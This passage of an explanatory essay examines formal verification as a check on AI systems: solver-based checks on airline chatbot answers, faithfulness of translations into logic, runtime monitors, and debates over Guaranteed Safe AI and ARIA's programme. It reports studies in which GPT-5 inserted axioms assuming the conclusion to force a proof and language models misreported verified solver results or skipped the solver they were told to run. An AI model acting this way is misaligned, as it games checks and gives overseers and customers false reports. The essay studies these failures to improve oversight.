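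A checker that approved nothing would have scored 100% on soundness. Approving everything would have scored 67% on this test, and 99% if the chatbot being checked got only 1% of its answers wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of correct answers approved. Anyone who quotes the paper's 99% soundness figure should include that share.

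They ran the same test with a language model as judge, which reads the document and the answer and gives its opinion without a solver:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's check, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| AWS's check, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Judge, three opinions that must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
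| Judge, one opinion after extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

AWS's check approved the fewest wrong answers, mainly because it approved the fewest answers overall. With only 10 errors among 179 approvals, the true share of wrong approvals could easily be from 3% to 10%, so the differences in the last column may be due to chance.

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 95% of them correct, and the rates from the test carry over. AWS's check would approve about 1,420 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. The judge with extended reasoning would approve about 5,225 correct answers and 44 wrong ones. The check would prevent 35 more false promises than the judge would, but the airline would have about 3,840 more answers to revise or pass to employees, or 110 for each additional false promise avoided. If a false promise costs $650, roughly what Moffatt won in damages, the check saves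 money only if handling a refused answer costs less than about $6. The check looks much more worthwhile where a mistake can injure someone.

The test put AWS's check at a disadvantage in one respect, because nobody had corrected the formal rules. In a small second study, An and colleagues tested the check on 62 answers (44 correct and 18 wrong) about the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. With uncorrected rules, the check approved 11 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. After people had spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. This is encouraging, but with only 18 wrong answers in the test, a check that approved 15% of wrong answers on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of them. Also, only about a third of the test answers were new to the people who had corrected the rules.

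A chatbot can also use the solver's explanation to revise an answer and submit it again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But revising an answer until the check approves it can also produce a wrong answer that the check approves by mistake. When An and colleagues let a chatbot revise its answers to the ConditionalQA questions up to ten times, approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6%. A language-model judge then rejected more than two-fifths of the approved answers. That judge also rejects many correct answers, so the number of wrong approvals is unknown.

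### How models mistranslate

A model that has to produce a proof might distort its translation of the premises to make a proof possible. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this behavior on 303 short logic problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion that might or might not follow. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean and then prove or refute the conclusion.

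Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when a model translated the rules and wrote the proof in one pass. In some runs, they told the model which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Even then, the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of what the models wrote.

The results changed when a model had to finish the translation first and then write the proof without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, mostly on problems where its first attempts at a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, it assumed the conclusion. In the refund case, a model doing this would fail to prove that the request earns the lower fare and then add that claim to the rules. A program can easily detect this by comparing the axioms before and after the proof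 stage.

DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors were in the translation itself, where they are much harder to detect. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event. The model translated the premise as being about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion, although it had written in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. In another problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues used a language model to look for unfaithful translations, and it missed the second error, so there may be more errors than they counted.

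A translator can also correct a mistake that it was supposed to preserve. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *FaithformBench*, using 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning and altered versions that were meant to be wrong. A faithful translation of a wrong step is a false statement, so if Lean can prove the translation, the translation has changed the step's meaning. One step correctly derived 45 from 3^x = 5, and Cornish and colleagues changed the 45 to 51. Kimina, a model trained to translate into Lean, then declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premises contradicted each other and the false conclusion followed.

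All four specialised translators tested did this often, and those that were better at translating correct steps did it more. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it significantly less. These were mathematical steps, so the rates may differ for fare rules, but the same error would defeat the purpose of a check. If the chatbot promises the lower fare to someone who has finished travelling, a translator might write "has not yet travelled", since that is when the promise would make sense. The translation would pass the solver's check, and the customer would receive the false promise.

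Some translations fail because the formal language has no term for something that matters. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system for translating requirements into a logic of events over time, reports that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalizing driving law. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, warns about this problem with the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether it is fake, the translation drops the word "fake", and the check may approve the sentence because the rest of the argument is valid.

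### Putting the result back into words

Even if both translations are faithful and the solver is right, the customer reads a sentence that a person or program wrote afterwards. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, point out that a solver can supply a certificate that another program can check, but the certificate covers only the solver's result, not this sentence. They gave five language models a verified result to report, along with misleading text from an untrusted source. The models sometimes reported the opposite of the verified conclusion. In some cases they repeated the solver's result correctly and then contradicted it, so a monitor that compared only the reported result with the solver's would have missed the contradiction.

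Stricter instructions to the models reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Huang and Deng recommend letting an ordinary program work out the conclusion from the solver's result and print it. If the result is "Invalid", an airline's program could print "Our rules do not allow this fare for your request", followed by the rule that the solver used. This removes the language model from the last step but does not prevent mistakes in the translation. An airline that wants its chatbot to explain the decision in friendlier words would have to check the new wording too, which requires another translation.

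Huang and Deng studied deliberate interference, so their work does not show how often a model misreports a result by accident. A simpler failure is also possible, because AWS's check returns its findings but does not block anything. An airline has to write its own software to hold back an answer the check did not approve.

### What better translation cannot fix

Even perfectly translated rules would fail to settle many ordinary questions, because people who write rules leave a lot unsaid. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Know Your Limits*, using real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a claim, and the original labels recorded whether the clause supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither ("neutral"). Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by the standard a solver uses, under which a clause supports a claim only if the claim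 follows from it. They moved 89 examples to "neutral" and only 18 out of it.

One clause, for instance, covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that it covers information given in conversation, but a solver can't derive this unless somebody adds the premise that conversation is a form of disclosure. Similarly, a clerk who sees that Moffatt's grandmother has died assumes that a grandmother is immediate family, but a solver returns "Satisfiable" until somebody adds that premise.

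Wang and colleagues then tested five language models on a set they had enlarged to 610 examples. When the models judged the claims directly, they treated a neutral claim as supported in 12% to 30% of all examples. When the models translated the texts and a solver decided, this fell to between 1% and 13%. But the solver was less accurate overall than the same model deciding for itself from the formal translation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 74.5% when the solver decided and 83% when the model did. The solver often returned "neutral" because the translation lacked a needed assumption, and some of the code the models wrote for it was faulty.

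The models were more accurate, but they sometimes reported a classification that the solver would not have given, even though Wang and colleagues had told them to run it. A company that advertises solver-checked answers should therefore have its software call the solver directly.

It is also unclear which assumptions a translator may add. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly about whether a claim needed an extra assumption. If experts cannot agree on what a clause implies, no translation of it will seem correct to all of them.

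Vague terms cause a related problem. An airline could replace "immediate family" with a list of relatives, but that would change the rule and wrongly exclude an aunt who raised the passenger. It is better to list the relatives who clearly count and those who clearly do not, and leave the rest undecided. The solver then returns "Satisfiable" for the aunt, and an employee decides. This makes the formal rules a conservative model of the airline's policy.

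Exceptions are harder. Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists circumstances in which such passengers do get refunds. The translator turned both parts into strict rules. When An and colleagues asked about a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board, the check returned "Impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules, so they could fix the first. Lawmakers can also use Catala, a programming language for statutes that lets exceptions override general rules. But both methods handle only exceptions that somebody has written down. If Air Canada's staff had always accepted late requests from passengers in hospital, but no document mentioned it, a translator would have no way of finding out.

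When two rules really conflict, a faithful translation of them conflicts too. The solver can show an employee which rules conflict, but only someone with authority over the rules can decide which one applies.

Finally, the customer supplies many of the facts. If a passenger claims that her grandmother died last week, the check takes this as a premise and returns "Valid" even if the claim is false. An airline can reduce this risk by taking dates from its booking system and asking for documents. The same problem arises when the facts come from an AI model. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a check that uses rules audited by clinicians to test whether the diagnosis in an AI-written radiology report follows from the report's findings. The check made the diagnoses more reliable and lost only a modest number of correct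 ones. But if the model lists a nonexistent fracture among the findings and then diagnoses it, the report can still pass.

### What each remedy catches

Developers mainly rely on three remedies, which catch different errors:

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People review the formal rules | Wrong conditions, lost exceptions, conflicting rules | Mistakes in translating each new answer, and cases that the reviewers did not think of |
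| Repeated translations must agree | Random slips, and sentences with more than one reading | Mistakes that all the translations share |
| The system abstains when in doubt | Errors that leave some sign of trouble | Errors that leave no sign |

Human review is the only one of the three that can add knowledge missing from the document. AWS helps reviewers by displaying the rules in stiff English generated from templates, so that no language model can misstate them. It also uses the solver to generate test cases whose results are certain to follow from the formal rules. If a reviewer disagrees with a result, the mistake must be in the rules, not in the translation of the test.

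However, one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which would take a reviewer about 24 hours to check at one minute each. Only the rules that a proof uses add to the doubt about its conclusion, so she should start with the ones that customers' questions involve most often.

In June 2026 the company announced tools that automate more of this work (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One is for customers who have written their own tests. De Millo and colleagues' warning about specifications applies here, because a tool that adjusts the rules until every test passes may produce rules that fit those tests but few other cases. Reviewers should withhold some tests from the tool so they can check the adjusted rules against them.

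In An and colleagues' main test, requiring three translations to agree prevented 17 of the 27 wrong approvals that occurred with a single translation, but it also lost 148 of the 317 correct ones. If the translators made their mistakes independently, three of them would rarely make the same one, and far fewer than 10 wrong approvals should have remained. Some of those 10 probably came from errors in the formal rules, which were the same for all three translators.

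Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use agreement differently in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A language model translates a rule into logic, translates the result back into English without seeing the original, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they are not, a model looks for the step where the meaning changed and repairs that step, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from two Texas codes.

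To check whether passing the solver's test indicated a faithful translation, the researchers had a separate language model compare each original rule with its English retranslation. Signs of a changed meaning were 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among the rules that failed the test as among those that passed, so passing is some evidence of a faithful translation, but not very strong evidence. The repairs also depended on which model diagnosed the error. GPT-5.2 was unreliable at this, and results improved when Claude replaced it for diagnosis alone.

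Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the two formal versions can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the model translates "after the travel is complete" as "after departure". The formal rule translates back into English as "requests made after departure do not qualify", and translating that sentence gives the same formal rule again. The rule passes the test, but Moffatt's request of 17 November fails for the wrong reason.

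Disagreement between translations is more informative than agreement, because it means that at least one translation is wrong or the text has more than one meaning. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, with settings that make its output more varied. When the translations differ, engineers can rewrite the requirement before anyone builds on it. An airline could do the same with its fare rules before publishing them.

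Abstention is the easiest remedy to add, but it led AWS's check to refuse 962 correct answers. It is a good policy if employees handle the refused answers well. If they are overworked, or approve whatever the chatbot suggested, wrong answers still reach customers and the test results no longer describe what those customers experience.

### A fair contest with a second model

An and colleagues' test does not settle whether a solver-based check is better than a language-model judge, because the two methods approved very different numbers of answers, the wrong answers were artificial, and nobody had corrected the formal rules. Other researchers can't repeat the test exactly because the enlarged set of questions is not public. Nearly all of An's team also work for the company that sells the solver-based check.

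A better test would use real answers from deployed chatbots, including the mistakes they make on their own. Experts on each policy would label the answers without knowing what either method had decided, and would have a separate label for questions the policy leaves open. The labelling would need care, since *NeuroSTAR* examined the standard datasets in its field and removed 48% of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

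Both methods should get the same amount of human help. If reviewers spend ten hours correcting the formal rules, somebody should also spend ten hours clarifying the document and writing worked examples for the judge. A judge that reads the formal rules is also worth testing. When An and colleagues gave their judge the formal rules in place of the document, it approved 18 wrong answers instead of 26, and 259 correct ones instead of 304. Part of the benefit of formalization may come from stating the rules clearly, with or without a solver.

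Researchers should compare the share of approved answers that are wrong when both methods approve the same number. To match the numbers, the judge could rate its confidence in each answer, and the researchers would count only its most confident approvals, as many as the solver-based check had made. If the true shares were 1% and 0.5%, showing the difference reliably would take about 5,000 approved answers from each method, whereas An and colleagues had 179.

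Researchers should also record what happens after a mistake. When the solver-based check approves a false promise, its record lists the rules it used, and an employee who finds the wrong rule can correct it for every later customer. A judge's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its verdict, and a new instruction may not change the next verdict. If the two methods make equally many mistakes at first, researchers could continue the test for several months, have employees correct each mistake they find, and count how often the same mistakes recur.

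## Whether premises about the physical and social world can be trusted

Before anyone can prove that an AI system is safe to drive cars, run power grids or screen orders for DNA, they need premises about the world, such as how slippery a road is or whom a new virus will infect. In the Guaranteed Safe AI design, these premises make up the world model. An airline that finds a gap in its fare rules can decide what the rule should be, but people can support premises about the world only by observation, and they may fail to observe something that matters.

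### Rules with endless exceptions

People can always think of another condition to add to a rule about the world, however many they have already added. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and in 1980 he used a rowing boat to explain it. Suppose a robot has to cross a river, and one of its premises is that anyone with a rowing boat can cross. The premise is false if the boat has no oars, so somebody adds the condition that the oars are there. The premise is still false if the oars are broken or don't fit the boat, if the boat leaks, or if the river has frozen.

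McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that nothing unusual prevents the crossing unless its premises imply otherwise. In effect, the rule becomes:

If the robot has a boat with oars, and nothing else is wrong, it can cross.

This keeps the rule short, but the phrase "nothing else is wrong" now covers all the missing exceptions, and no proof can establish that it is true. People can only estimate how likely it is from past cases, as with the airline's premise that no unwritten exception applies.

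### Writing knowledge down by hand

Researchers have tried to write such rules on a large scale. In the 1970s a team at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred rules taken from doctors. In a blind test published in 1979, outside specialists judged its prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis acceptable 65% of the time. The figures for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

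Programs of this kind, called expert systems, were also useful in business. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and its staff were changing roughly half of them every year to keep up with the company's products.

Expert systems did badly on cases outside their subject and gave no warning. Douglas Lenat gave the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases. Given a description of a rusty car, it would conclude that the car had measles, because the people who wrote its rules had assumed that the patient was a person. Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply the everyday knowledge that experts have but never mention.

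Cyc's staff then ran into the qualification problem. They gave Cyc a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people contain no electrical parts, and it treated Fred and his razor as a single object, so it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Staff could repair that rule, but each repair covered only an exception that somebody had noticed. They also divided the rules into contexts, so that "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" could both stay in the system without contradiction.

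Even after all this work, most of Cyc's rules were only usually true. That may be good enough for a program that gives advice, but a proof that a car will not hit anyone needs premises that always hold, or at least a figure for how often they fail.

The supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI know this history. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wrote that people cannot hard-code a language for describing the world, though the pioneers of AI had imagined they could. He wanted AI models to help experts build mathematical models of particular systems, such as a power grid, and teams of people to audit the results. This would avoid much of the labour that Cyc required, but the auditors would still have to notice which exceptions were missing.

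### Dickson's argument

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term, though he accepted that people can prove things about software. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and Dickson cited an analysis that put software at about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

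A proof about the rest would need rules for the physical processes involved, and sciences such as biology have no complete set of such rules. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen to have as few genes as possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated than that one.

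The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. Researchers at Google have mapped about a millionth of a human brain in detail, and the data fill 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain would take about a million times as much, and the map would describe one person's brain at one moment.

Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and data, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. He pointed out that a buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer still has to find out whether the proof describes her own machine, which may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. He concluded that people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods, but he thought formal methods would still help to make cars and drones safer.

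### What Omohundro and Ammann replied

Steve Omohundro answered in the comments that physicists already have a complete theory of the particles and forces that matter in everyday life. Other commenters disputed this. Even if he is right, the theory does not supply usable premises. For example, nobody can calculate from it how well a worn tyre grips a wet road, so engineers measure the grip.

Omohundro's better argument was that engineers do well without such calculations. They designed the roughly five million bridges in use with equations and tables of tested materials, and very few collapse. If someone wrote the design rules in Lean, an AI system could prove that its bridge followed them. Another commenter objected that these rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably obey every rule and exploit something the rules leave out. Omohundro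 agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and wants much stricter rules for that reason.

They also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in March 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers, killing six people. Omohundro asked how much designs with proven protection against such failures would be worth. A critic replied that the answer depends on the model, because power sources on a circuit diagram never fail. Investigators later traced the blackout to a loose wire, which a badly placed label had kept from going all the way into its socket. A proof about the ship's electrical system would very likely have assumed that the wires were connected.

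Omohundro was right that people can sometimes prove things about a system's distant future without simulating it. His example was a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, the spring has stiffness k, and x is the distance from the resting position, the energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Without friction, E never changes. Neither term can be negative, so ½kx² is at most E, and x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting position forever.

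This proof needs only an upper limit on the weight's energy, E, at the start, not its exact position. Friction in a real spring reduces E, so the premise that E never changes is false. But the same conclusion follows from the weaker premise that E never increases, which is true until someone pushes the weight.

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on such guarantees, made a similar point in a reply to Dickson and other critics. She argued that a world model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be precise. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A conservative model of this kind needs neither a complete set of rules nor exact starting data.

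Ammann applied this to viruses. She wrote that one could guarantee a virus cannot infect people by comparing each protein it can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This would not require simulating a body, but she acknowledged that it is too hard at present and would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

Even if biologists could do it, the test would leave gaps. A virus that destroys wheat never enters a human cell, but it could cause a famine. Another virus might be unable to infect people today but become able to after a few mutations. Biologists could widen the test to include crops and likely mutations, but each addition would make it reject more harmless orders. Ammann is right that Dickson asked for more precision than a safety proof needs. In biology, though, nobody has yet shown that a model can be conservative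 enough to be true and still allow most harmless work.

Omohundro's own proposal for DNA was more modest. A synthesizer would make only sequences that a trusted body had approved with a digital signature, and its designers would prove that nobody could bypass this restriction. The proof would need no theory of disease, because the trusted body would judge which sequences are dangerous.

Ammann also accepted that some guarantees may hold only for short periods. In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. An error that doubles at every step is about 1,000 times larger after ten steps and a million times larger after 20, so a conservative model soon has to allow for almost anything. She thinks the approach suits well-understood, non-chaotic fields, such as power grids and supply chains.

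### A car that has to stop in time

The price of a conservative premise is easy to calculate for a car. Suppose it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react, and then loses at least a metres per second of speed every second. It stops within the distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act. Braking then takes at most v/a seconds, and at a steady rate the average speed is v/2, which gives the second term. At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of at least 6 m/s², the distance is

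d = 20 × 0.5 + 400/12 = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

A car with good tyres can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road, but perhaps not on a wet one. If the engineers assume only 3 m/s², their premise is true on many more roads, but the stopping distance rises to 76.7 metres. The table also shows how fast the car may go when only 43.3 metres of clear road is visible.

| Braking assumed in the proof | Stopping distance from 72 km/h | Highest speed with 43.3 metres of clear road |
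|---|---|---|
| At least 6 m/s² | 43 metres | 72 km/h |
| At least 3 m/s² | 77 metres | 53 km/h |
| At least 1 m/s² | 210 metres | 32 km/h |

The last row might be right for ice. A premise true on every road in every condition would have to allow for brakes that have no effect, and then the car could never move.

Engineers can test these premises without understanding the physics of rubber. If a vehicle decelerates at 3 m/s² or more in all of 3,000 test stops on randomly chosen roads, engineers can be 95% confident that the premise fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such roads. The result applies only to the weather and tyres in the test, so summer tests don't show whether the premise holds in the first snow of winter.

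Dickson's argument does not rule out a proof like this, which uses one measured number and no data about atoms. But the proof guarantees only that the car can stop within a certain distance. If another car pulls out 20 metres ahead, the proof does not apply, and the engineers need further premises about how other people drive.

### What a monitor can add

The car can use different premises in different conditions. A monitor, a program that checks the premises while the system is running, could estimate grip from the road's temperature and from small slips of the wheels. The car would then drive at 72 km/h on dry roads and slow to 53 km/h when the grip was in doubt. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but this one holds only while its premises are true,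 so someone has to keep checking them.

Monitors can also make up for an AI system that nobody can verify. In a design called black-box simplex, an AI system drives the car, and a simple, verified backup controller can take over. Several times a second, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop in time after the AI system's next command. If not, the backup controller brakes. The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so the neural network can be any size. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, lists this design along with a low-level safety monitor that other researchers added to a learned driving program.

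Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has carried a system that works in much the same way. It keeps calculating whether the aircraft can still pull up before hitting the ground, and takes over from the pilot at the last moment. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This experience, though not a proof, shows that a monitor with a backup can work at high speed.

A monitor is useful only if it notices the failure early enough. Suppose an obstacle appears 43.3 metres ahead of a car at 72 km/h, and the road allows braking of only 3 m/s². The monitor detects this as soon as the brakes act, when 33.3 metres are left. The car hits the obstacle at

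√(20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3) = √200 ≈ 14 metres per second

or about 51 km/h. The monitor has correctly reported that the premise is false, and it makes no difference. To be safe, the car had to be down to 53 km/h before it reached the slippery stretch. Slowing that much on dry road takes about 25 metres, including the time to react, so the monitor needed at least that much warning, perhaps from a sensor that looks ahead or from another car.

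A monitor compares its observations with the model's predictions, so it can miss an unforeseen cause whose effects look like something in the model, as the moon's reflections did at Thule.

More sensitive monitors give more false alarms. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 is dangerously slippery, and a monitor detects 99% of the dangerous stretches but also raises an alarm on 1% of the others. Over 100,000 stretches, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and give 999 false alarms. A car that slows down for each false alarm loses only a little time, but a power grid that cut off a district for each one would do more harm than good. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that false alarms and missed threats have very different consequences in a grid, and that attackers can also target the detector.

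Someone also has to specify which changes the monitor should detect. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the world models in current AI systems are built to predict and often leave out the assumptions behind a safety claim. Such a model may learn that poor visibility and collisions are correlated, but engineers need to know how worsening visibility during a journey would affect the car's safety, which is a causal question.

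A premise learned from accurate records can still be wrong about causes. If drivers slow down in fog, accident records may show no more collisions in fog than in sunshine. A model that learned only from those records could treat fog as harmless, and a car that relied on the model would not slow down. Zou and her colleagues at the University of York are working on what they call structural causal world models, which are meant to support reasoning about safety claims. Her June 2026 article sets out the problem and announces the approach but gives no results.

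### Results in transport and power

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, has driverless trains. Its developers proved about 27,800 statements about the safety-critical software and reported that neither tests nor early service revealed any bugs in it. The premises about the physical railway were also unusually reliable, partly because engineers had built the line to make them true. Tunnels keep cars off the track and platform doors keep passengers off it, though nobody can rebuild every public road this way. Railway engineers also tend to assume weaker brakes than their trains have, as in the second row of the table for the car.

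A proof can be useful even where its premises are rough. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) studied ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close. They proved which instructions are safe if the other aircraft keeps its course and the pilot responds within a set time. They then found that some instructions in a version of the real system conflicted with the theorem. The designers could examine those cases even if real pilots don't always respond in time.

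Evidence about power grids is weaker, because much of it comes from simulations. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tests a scheme for protecting grid devices on a standard model network with 30 connection points. The researchers state that a single benchmark cannot support general claims about power systems. Their equations also leave out some of the voltage changes and cascading failures through which blackouts often spread.

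### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to test the idea on a real system. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He promised to show, in at least one narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid, that an AI system with a quantitative guarantee would perform better than existing methods and be more robust. He also wanted an organisation to use such a system in its daily work.

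One of the nine teams funded to work on applications would use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Grid operators had not adopted such methods because the methods lacked safety guarantees.

ARIA then cancelled its plan, budgeted at £18 million, for a separate team to develop AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected, which made such a team seem much less valuable. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and moved to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects.

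The physical projects from the first round continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists another project with the drug company AstraZeneca, which runs until November 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to AI making cyberattacks more dangerous and to work on software having an effect sooner, not to any failure of its physical models. These are good reasons, but as a result, the demonstration that would have tested Dickson's argument has not taken place. In its statements from 2025 and 2026, ARIA does not report any physical system in regular use under such a guarantee.

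In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann still plans to extend the work to physical systems as the tools improve. She leaves open whether ARIA will fund another round of applications in 2027, when the programme ends. She writes that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. For models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith recommended the same change for computer programs.

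### Harms that depend on how people react

In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, and 71 people died. An older relative of ACAS X had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended too, because an air traffic controller had told them to. The system's designers had relied on the premise that pilots would follow its instructions. That premise was false in this case, and no flaw in the system's calculations caused the collision. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow the system even if a controller disagrees, which made the premise more reliable but not certain.

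When people can affect a system only through something physical, engineers can often calculate an upper limit on the effect without predicting anyone's behaviour. Suppose a million electric cars can each draw 7 kilowatts, and each has a 10% chance of charging at any given moment. If the drivers act independently, demand averages 700 megawatts and almost never exceeds 710. But if they all wait for the same low price at 2 a.m., demand may jump to 7,000 megawatts. A conservative model can assume 7,000 megawatts, because the chargers cannot supply more, whatever the drivers decide.

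No device like a charger limits the effect of a sentence. Dickson asked how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answers will not misinform people, when even a genuine photograph can mislead if someone shows it in the wrong context. A specification that allows only true statements would allow the photograph. A better one would require that no reader comes to believe anything false, but proving that would take a model of every reader and everyone they might forward the answer to. Ammann agrees that her approach is not promising for chatbots. She also considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless individual differences average out over large numbers of people.

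Researchers can still define and measure such a harm. They could ask 1,000 people what they believe about a subject, show half of them the chatbot's answers, and ask them all again. If those who saw the answers now hold more false beliefs than the rest, the answers have done harm that anyone can check. The result is an estimate for people like those in the study at that time, and it may change once readers learn to distrust the chatbot or rely on it.

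Developers can also specify the output instead of its effects. A chatbot allowed to promise only the fares in the rules would not have misled Moffatt about his refund, and proving that it keeps to this limit requires no premise about how he would react. But people still have to choose the specification based on what they expect will prevent the harm, and they may choose badly, as the attack on WPA2 showed.

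People also disagree about what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. ARIA has funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how specifications can reflect a society's values. If they find a fair way to choose a limit, such as how often a power grid may cut off a hospital, engineers could use that limit as a specification in a proof. But even a fair procedure would not give engineers a formal definition of "do not manipulate people".

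### A demonstration both sides could accept

An electricity network with many home batteries and electric cars would be a suitable test because Ammann expects guarantees to work for power grids, and such a network involves both physical equipment and people's choices. Before the test began, the developers would publish their world model, the safety limits and a proven upper bound on how often the network would exceed those limits. An independent organisation would then run the system in several districts for at least a year, while similar districts kept existing methods for comparison.

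Suppose that, according to the proof, the network in one district will exceed its limits in at most one hour in 1,000, or about nine of the 8,760 hours in a year. If it exceeded them in 25 hours spread over the year, the world model would almost certainly be wrong. If it never exceeded them, the bound might be right, or the system might have been so cautious that it left most of the batteries idle. The AI system should therefore also have to deliver cheaper or more reliable power than the existing methods.

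The organisers should hire people to attack the system, since a premise that holds under ordinary conditions may fail when someone is trying to break it. Whenever a premise fails, they should record when the monitor detected the failure and how long the backup took to make the network safe. If the monitor usually detects failures too late, its alarms are not a reason to trust the guarantee.

If the bounds held in several districts, under attack, and with better performance than before, Dickson's claim would be too broad. If they held only when the system did very little, he would be right in practice. Neither result would settle the dispute about DNA. To test that separately, biologists could submit thousands of harmless orders mixed with dangerous sequences that the screening model's developers had never seen, then count the harmless orders it flagged and the dangerous ones it missed. This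 test could not include pathogens that nobody has thought of yet.
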